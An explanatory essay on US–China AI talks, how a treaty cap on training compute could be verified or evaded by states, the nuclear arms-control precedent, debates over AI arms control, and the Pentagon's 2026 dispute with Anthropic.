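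Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, published a fairly practical agenda for the November round. *What Will the November China–US AI Dialogue Discuss?* recommends that the two sides first define a "major risk" and decide which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens if someone doesn't report. This would give the channel a procedure for carrying out what has so far only been promised. The account also wants more countries to have a voice, and Washington is likely to object to that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

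Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists is another promising subject, because an engineered disease could spread through both countries wherever it started. Each government would gain from screening orders for synthetic DNA even if the other did it badly. Rules on AI models are harder to agree on. A promise not to publish the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon might hurt Chinese companies more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

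The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also requires less trust than it might seem, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. But a government that built an automatic "dead hand" system anyway would be unlikely to announce it.

Talks can be useful even if they produce no agreement. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably learn similar things about the United States, so each delegation has reason to attend but also to say little. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For many risks, they could compare methods without handing over a model.

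### What a stronger agreement could limit

To slow the race itself, the two countries would have to limit something that helps one of them win it.

| What the agreement limits | How the other country could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Lists of data centres, power use, inspection of training records | Hidden sites, and new methods that need less compute |
| Number of chips | Factory output, sales records, counts on site, chips that report their location | Smuggling, and the cost to ordinary civilian users |
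| Military uses | Shared procedures, observers at exercises, records after an incident | Armed forces can change software overnight and keep real weapons secret |
| Release of models | Tests of any model that a company publishes or sells | Companies can still use a dangerous model internally |

Release is the easiest of these to check, because a Chinese tester can use an American product and an American tester can download Chinese weights. Abiri proposes in Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries already have some version of such rules, so they could compare them without creating a new institution. But a release rule would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

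Military uses are the hardest to check. An inspector who watches an officer approve each strike that an AI system recommends would struggle to tell whether the officer is weighing each recommendation carefully or has four seconds to decide and approves them all. The understanding that Bessent described would therefore depend almost entirely on trust, unless the two armed forces agreed on details such as how long a person must have to decide and what records to keep.

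### A cap on training runs, step by step

A cap on the size of training runs falls between these extremes. It could, for example, bar both countries from training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53.

The two sides first have to agree on what counts toward a cap on training compute. If they count only pretraining, a developer can do the rest of the training through reinforcement learning. If they count each model separately, a developer can stop just below the cap, rename the model and continue training it. So the total has to include every stage of training and every earlier model that the new one builds on. Even then, someone would have to decide whether to include the compute used to train a stronger model that the new one was distilled from.

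**Declaration.** Each country then lists its large data centres, with their owners, power supplies and numbers of AI chips. The size of a forbidden run determines which data centres matter. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Reaching the cap in that time takes about 290,000 such chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they need about 430 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

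**Finding hidden sites.** Satellites can spot a building that size, along with its cooling equipment and power lines. Spies, employees and electricity records can help too. Analysts can also compare the number of chips declared with the numbers made and sold, but this comparison is imprecise. Nanos and colleagues had to infer from customs prices that about a million restricted chips had reached China. If a similar estimate were wrong by a third, the missing chips would be enough for a training run at the cap.

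**Checking declared sites.** A data centre that serves customers can also train models, so counting its chips does not show which it is doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested one solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would have to keep training records that explained each snapshot. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check the records.

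Inspectors would only have to rerun a random sample. If 5 percent of the records were false, 50 random checks would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1 percent were false, the chance would fall to about 40 percent, so inspectors would need many more checks to catch someone who falsified only a few records.

**Detecting a breach.** Imagine that a Chinese company declares a data centre with 300,000 chips for customer services, then secretly starts a forbidden 100-day training run there. Customer demand usually falls at night, but the site's power use barely drops. American analysts notice after 45 days. This is only a clue, because the company might be doing permitted research overnight. Washington asks for an explanation, inspectors arrive on day 60, and by day 75 they have snapshots that the company can't explain from its records.

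**Response.** The United States declares itself free of the cap and starts its own 100-day run, which finishes 75 days after the Chinese one. The lead China gained by cheating is a little shorter than the 93-day lag Raschka measured for the best Chinese open model. If AI is improving at an ordinary pace, the United States can tolerate that lead. If the new model can rapidly improve itself, 75 days may be far too long. An agreement could shorten the delay by letting inspectors visit at a day's notice, or by letting each country prepare a run in advance and start it only if the other cheats. However, preparing such runs would keep some of the race going.

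The cap would also become easier to evade each year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of skill by two thirds a year, after two years a developer could match today's forbidden model with about 32,000 chips and 48 megawatts. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more companies and ordinary data centres under inspection.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains much of what makes limits on AI hard to verify. Verification is hard when inspectors can't easily distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look very closely to catch cheating, and may learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. AI has both features. An inspector who can tell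 a training run from a model serving customers might also see a new algorithm, or find out which intelligence agency rents nearby computers.

Technical tools could ease this conflict. For example, the inspectors could rerun training on a sealed computer that reported only whether the records matched. Both governments would have to trust the computer, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it, so they would probably need to build it together.

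Imperfect verification can still help. In the trust-dilemma version of the earlier worked example, where losing was worth 75, a state did better to be careful if it believed there was more than about a 41 percent chance that its rival was also being careful. Even mediocre inspections might produce that much confidence. But when losing was worth only 20, no amount of confidence made being careful the better choice, and an agreement would also have had to punish cheating or make coming second less bad.

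### The nuclear precedent

American and Soviet negotiators often limited the weapons and tests that each side could check without inspectors. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites to count missile silos. The superpowers accepted inspectors at each other's bases only later. An AI agreement that followed this example might start with limits on released models and declared data centres, and leave secret military software for a later decade.

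The nuclear comparison is less helpful beyond that point. Limiting AI could restrict civilian uses such as hospital equipment and office software, whereas nuclear warheads have no civilian use. Governments own their warheads and can account for them, but private companies own most AI chips and develop most of the models. A thief can also copy a model's weights to another site, which is impossible with a missile. A few hidden warheads would have made little difference between arsenals of many thousands, but one hidden training run could matter enormously if it produced the first model able to improve itself quickly.

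### For and against AI arms control

The historian Niall Ferguson argued in June 2026 for détente with China and for AI arms control. Détente was the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic weapons while remaining rivals. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr had made a related case in February for mutual restraint and reassurance. Such restraint can begin without a treaty. For instance, the United States could promise not to use AI to attack Chinese nuclear command systems, and keep that promise as long as it saw no sign of China doing the same to American ones.

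In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg called AI arms control a disastrous mistake. The worry is that lawyers, journalists and disgruntled employees can expose American companies that break a treaty, while a Chinese company that Beijing orders to cheat has much less to fear. The United States is also ahead, so a cap could hold it back while China catches up, as in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

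This worry has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, in 1972 and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme. If an AI treaty had no means of verification, a country could likewise sign it and secretly break it.

Supporters of arms control can answer that this is an argument for inspections, not against agreements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors checked that more than 2,600 missiles had been destroyed. Opponents can reply that inspectors have no comparable way to check that people have forgotten an algorithm, and that the United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty anyway. The opponents seem to me to be right on this point, at least until someone shows that the inspection tools work on a real data centre.

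Supporters have a better reply to the argument about the American lead, which is that refusing to sign doesn't by itself make the United States safe. Chinese models are only months behind even without a treaty, and either country could lose control of a model that harms both. Bessent has defended the lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, but it hasn't prevented those attacks, and it doesn't stop an American model from escaping.

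The opponents can accept all of this and still ask what China would want in return. Beijing would probably ask for relief from the chip restrictions. If the United States released the chips first, it would be trading them for promises it couldn't check. It could instead release a limited number after each successful round of inspections. Washington would then also know where some of the chips went.

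Mazarr's approach withstands cheating better than a formal cap, because a country can withdraw a promise of restraint as soon as its rival breaks one. But it achieves less. Two governments that only reassure each other may both keep training larger models, and a friendlier tone between presidents does little to ease the pressure on a company to release one. Ferguson's approach has the advantage that a negotiated limit could apply to every company in both countries at once, which many people who want to slow down say they need.

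Much of the disagreement is about how much harm one successful act of cheating would do. Someone who expects AI to advance steadily, with rivals always a few months apart, can accept the 75-day loss in the worked case in exchange for a safer decade. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can't accept that loss, but also has the most reason to fear losing control of AI. That person most needs an agreement but would find it hardest to trust, which is a good case for developing the inspection tools now, while a mistake would still set a country back only by months. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a trial at one data centre in each country, running an old model that neither side minds the other seeing.

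## Why do commentators say so few people think strategically about AI?

Commentators who say few people think strategically about AI mean different things. Some mean that there is no great book or body of theory, others that there is no clear aim, and others that the government doesn't plan for bad outcomes. Many people now think strategically about AI, but they disagree about basic facts and have had little effect on the biggest decisions.

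### Who makes the complaint

The historian Niall Ferguson, who is Henry Kissinger's biographer, makes this claim most directly. Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) identified the central problem of nuclear strategy, which was that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be believable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) writes that "we desperately need someone of Kissinger's intellectual breadth and depth" to do the same for AI. But Kissinger himself co-wrote two books on AI, *The Age of AI* (2021) and *Genesis* (2024). If those books didn't meet the need, then it takes more than a thinker of Kissinger's stature to meet it.

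In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defence analyst Rehman (2025) says that nothing else in strategic studies quite rivals the richness of nuclear deterrence theory on mutual vulnerability, escalation and disruptive technology. He concludes, more as a recommendation than a complaint, that people working on AI should read the Cold War literature carefully. People sometimes cite him as saying that AI has no equivalent of deterrence theory, but his claim is about strategic studies as a whole.

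Anton Leicht objects that nobody has settled what winning the AI race means. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, he distinguished three possible aims. A country that wants military victory should guard its models and chips closely, while one that wants economic victory should sell as much AI as it can. A country that wants a sphere of influence should attach conditions to its sales so that buyers become allies. He thought American factions were still fighting over these aims from one decision to the next, and that China hadn't decided either.

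Chorev and Predd are more worried about planning. They point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolts and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each wrecked a president's foreign policy. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and Predd fear the same will happen with AI.

Former officials say similar things. Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that every confident policy argument about AI rests on hidden assumptions about how the technology will develop. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI at the White House, recalls that five years earlier many policy circles didn't take the highest-level risks seriously.

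Most of these commentators do strategic analysis for a living, so they may be inclined to think the world needs more of it. Their complaints are worth checking against what governments and analysts have produced.

### A test

Strategic thinking about AI consists of stating a goal, choosing means that lead to it, anticipating the rival's response, and weighing harms and benefits together, though a plan that does all of this can still be wrong.

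Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is an example of strategic thinking about AI. He set the goal of keeping democracies in the lead and chose means to reach it. He also predicted how China would respond and reserved part of the lead for safety. He explained each step, so critics can dispute any of them.

Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 is a weaker example of strategic thinking. Its goal is military speed, and its method is to adopt commercial models quickly. But it names no rival country, so it can hardly include a prediction of how one would respond, and it lets a board waive safety rules. That month's rule on chip exports is weaker still, because tying China's chip supply to American sales has no obvious connection to any of Leicht's three aims.

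These are only three examples, and official documents, unlike essays, have to satisfy several departments at once. Still, the complaint that few people think strategically about AI is truer of government decisions than of writing about them.

### Possible causes

One explanation is that companies hold the technical knowledge. Rehman worries that important military technology could develop without the US government's control or even its knowledge. The Manhattan Project's scientists, by contrast, worked for the state and in isolation. An analyst trying to estimate how long an American lead would last can't examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models.

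Company secrecy is a better explanation for poor estimates than for unclear policy aims. An official doesn't need access to a company's best model to decide whether the United States wants to sell chips to China or withhold them.

The people who understand AI have also worked apart from the people who understand war. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, recalls that strategists and foreign policy experts used to laugh at AI futurists, and describes a "tribal battle" now beginning among AI factions. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, admits in the ChinaTalk interview that he can't keep up with McGuire on what AI can do for nuclear policy. He thinks the same is true of many nuclear specialists who now work on AI. His admission is good evidence because experts seldom volunteer the limits of their expertise. But McGuire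 shows that people can move between the two fields, since he worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department before he worked on chips.

AI is harder to learn about because it changes quickly. Rehman notes that assessments of superintelligence seem to shift almost monthly, particularly on whether more compute will keep making models better. A book that takes two years to write may describe models that are no longer in use when it is published.

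But the main strategic questions change more slowly than the models do. In July 2025 Leicht put DeepSeek about six months behind the frontier and asked what would follow if the gap widened or narrowed. By one measure the gap has since fallen to three months, but his question still matters. Officials can also use new evidence to revise their view of which of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds they are in, without starting their analysis again.

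Small government teams are a more practical problem. Ferguson reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre, has a budget of just $10 million, less than one senior researcher at a top laboratory can earn. If each employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Splice Today's *Where's Today's Dr. Strangelove?* (2026), by Kenneth Silber, reports that the Pentagon has also downgraded its Office of Net Assessment, an internal think tank for long-term strategy. The centre's budget understates the government's effort, because the National Security Agency and other bodies also test models. But it is hard to find an American office whose main job is deciding what to do about the models rather than testing them.

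Finally, slogans attract more money than careful arguments. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". According to Ferguson, it raised more than $125 million in a year, over 12 times the testing centre's budget.

Officials have their own reasons to keep the language simple. Sullivan and Feldman observe that when officials call AI leadership a national priority, companies and investors expect favourable rules and invest accordingly. This may move more money, and faster, than an act of Congress. A carefully qualified statement would have less effect. The word "winning" also keeps a coalition together, because people who want to sell chips to China and people who want to withhold them can both support it. Of all these causes, officials'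 incentive to be vague best explains why the aims have stayed unclear for so long, and more experts or better information wouldn't remove it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over Anthropic's products shows how government policy can work against its own aims. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safety restrictions from its Claude models, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). McGuire says Anthropic did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, but thought the technology wasn't ready for them. When the company refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon declared it a "supply-chain risk". The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they couldn't do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

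Policy towards the company then changed direction repeatedly:

- Around the beginning of July the government lifted a separate set of restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending a dispute of several weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.
- On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the blacklisting, as Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported. Lin called it unlawful retaliation but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.
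- A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.
- By 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).
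- On 25 September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The reversals on the blacklist came from the courts, while the Pentagon held to its position. But a contractor deciding that month whether its programmers could use Claude would have had to follow two court rulings and a disagreement between two departments.

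The Pentagon had a defensible reason to stop buying Claude. A commander who depends on a model in wartime doesn't want its supplier to decide which missions are acceptable. That reason doesn't apply to contractors' unrelated business. If a company that makes aircraft engines uses Claude for its payroll, Anthropic gains no control over any weapon. Extending the ban to such uses would also have taken revenue from one of the American companies that keep the country ahead of China, in the same year that Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models within 30 days.

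The case is weaker evidence about motives. CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous military blogger, warns that there are few first-hand accounts and that the others sometimes conflict. Officials may have weighed all this and decided that making an example of Anthropic was worth the drawbacks. Secrecy and rapid change do not explain the dispute very well, because the Pentagon knew what Claude could do and what Anthropic objected to. Disagreement inside the government explains more of it.

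### How long the nuclear strategists took

People who compare AI strategy unfavourably with nuclear strategy are usually thinking of the late 1950s. Nuclear strategy's main ideas took up to 15 years to appear.

| Year | Work | Main idea | Where the author worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Bernard Brodie and others, *The Absolute Weapon* | Armed forces must now prevent wars rather than win them | Yale |
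| 1954 | Albert Wohlstetter and others, a classified study of bomber bases | A force that can't survive a surprise attack may invite one | RAND |
| 1957 | Kissinger, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* | Threats of all-out war aren't credible, so prepare for limited war | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 1959 | Wohlstetter, "The Delicate Balance of Terror" | Deterrence is difficult and doesn't follow automatically from owning bombs | RAND |
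| 1960 | Thomas Schelling, *The Strategy of Conflict* | Enemies bargain, and can gain by limiting their own choices | Harvard, after a year at RAND |
| 1960 | Herman Kahn, *On Thermonuclear War* | Nuclear wars could differ greatly in scale, so plan for each kind | RAND and Princeton |

Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI strategy is four years old and has reached the equivalent of 1949, when nuclear strategists had Brodie's book and little else. That starting date is debatable. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published their model of an AI race by 2016, which makes the field at least ten years old, but the AGI that most of these writers worry about doesn't exist yet, so AI strategists don't look slow on either count.

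They may still be too slow. Leaders faced the first crises of the nuclear age, including the Berlin blockade and the Korean War, before most of the works in the table appeared. If AGI arrives within a few years, a theory that takes 15 years to mature will also come too late.

Nuclear strategists also had some advantages. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949. Rehman writes that some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended. Rehman expects no equivalent signal when someone deploys the first superintelligence. Gardels points out in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that the two superpowers later learned a good deal about each other's forces and intentions through regular contact and arms control talks.

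The other advantage was having a customer for the research. RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force project, and Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases answered a question the Air Force had asked. His team found that bombers at overseas bases were dangerously exposed, and the Air Force changed its plans. In 1961 Robert McNamara brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon.

The strategists' influence did not guarantee good results. The missile gap dates from the same years, and they didn't prevent it. Silber, who calls the late 1950s and early 1960s a golden age for strategists, also recalls that Schelling used game theory to work out how bombing might force North Vietnam to give in. The bombing failed to do so. Specialists also disagreed about the strategists' most famous texts. Ferguson concedes that academic theorists never accepted Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, although it became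 part of NATO's plans. A new Kissinger's book on AI might therefore guide governments even if specialists rejected it.

### Thinkers, agreement or influence?

The number of people working on AI strategy is growing. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. RAND has also published the Rideout strategy and Jackson's case for resilience. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the papers by Kreps and colleagues, who include political scientists and a former OpenAI policy researcher. Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment has asked what beating China in AI would mean. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop by the Canadian think tank CIGI, advises governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years.

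*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) addresses the part of strategy that official plans most often leave out: how a leader should balance a duty to protect citizens against a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone, whatever their nationality. Cibralic argues that a leader should first rule out any strategy that carries too much risk of irreversible catastrophe for anyone, and only then favour citizens when choosing among the rest. Under this rule, a president couldn't justify a reckless race by pointing to its benefits for Americans, though someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

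The field is narrower than its list of publications suggests. Joel Predd of RAND co-wrote the warning about planning for the worst, helped edit the Pennsylvania papers, and co-wrote two more of the studies discussed below. Rehman also did the research for his essay at RAND. The field would benefit from a few more institutions with different funders and assumptions, and from more people who know both AI and nuclear strategy, but it already has more strategists than the complaint suggests.

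Agreement about AI strategy is even scarcer than strategic thinking. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, call the debates polarised and try to turn them towards concrete strategies. In a Fudan University summary for Chinese readers with the same title, Yuan (2026) describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as a threat to human existence. Both argue over speed and neglect the question of what people must keep whatever happens. Predd and colleagues answer that people must keep meaningful control over their own future. This requires a way for people to live with AI without losing that control, and enough stability between rival powers to give them time to build one. Yuan highlights the claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they lose the power to decide for themselves.

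This fairly describes a shared goal, but it may be too general to resolve much disagreement. Someone who fears a permanent Chinese dictatorship and someone who fears losing control of AI can both say they are protecting human control, even though the first will want to speed up AI development and the second will want to slow it down.

RAND's exercises suggest that much of the disagreement is about facts. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants' advice in one series of Day After AGI exercises depended on what they thought AGI was and how much time they thought they had. Better evidence could narrow such differences. Forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and researchers who expect gradual change have also found points of agreement, which they set out together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

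The most serious problem is that strategists have little influence. Governments don't need every strategist to agree before they act, as NATO's use of Kissinger's theory showed. But Trump postponed an executive order that agencies had negotiated for weeks after one telephone call, and the chip rules have changed direction several times without a settled view of their purpose. RAND's AGI centre is funded by gifts and RAND's own income, which helps keep it independent. It also means that no department has commissioned the work the way the Air Force commissioned Wohlstetter's, so none has to respond to it. Some politicians do pay attention. According to a Federation of American Scientists account, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts from RAND and Carnegie in January 2026 to discuss warning signs of AGI and measures worth taking in any case. Both are Democrats, and their party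 controlled neither the White House nor Congress.

In mid-2021 McGuire suggested that the United States declare that it wouldn't let AI make decisions on nuclear use. He remembers defence officials reacting with "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" A commitment to keep a human involved got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, he says, almost because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year, and Xi agreed to a simpler one with Biden in 2024. It helped that McGuire already worked in the White House, and that his proposal fitted into a sentence and cost nobody any money. Limits on training runs or chip sales are neither that simple nor free, so their supporters will probably need a department that wants the answer before they write the report.
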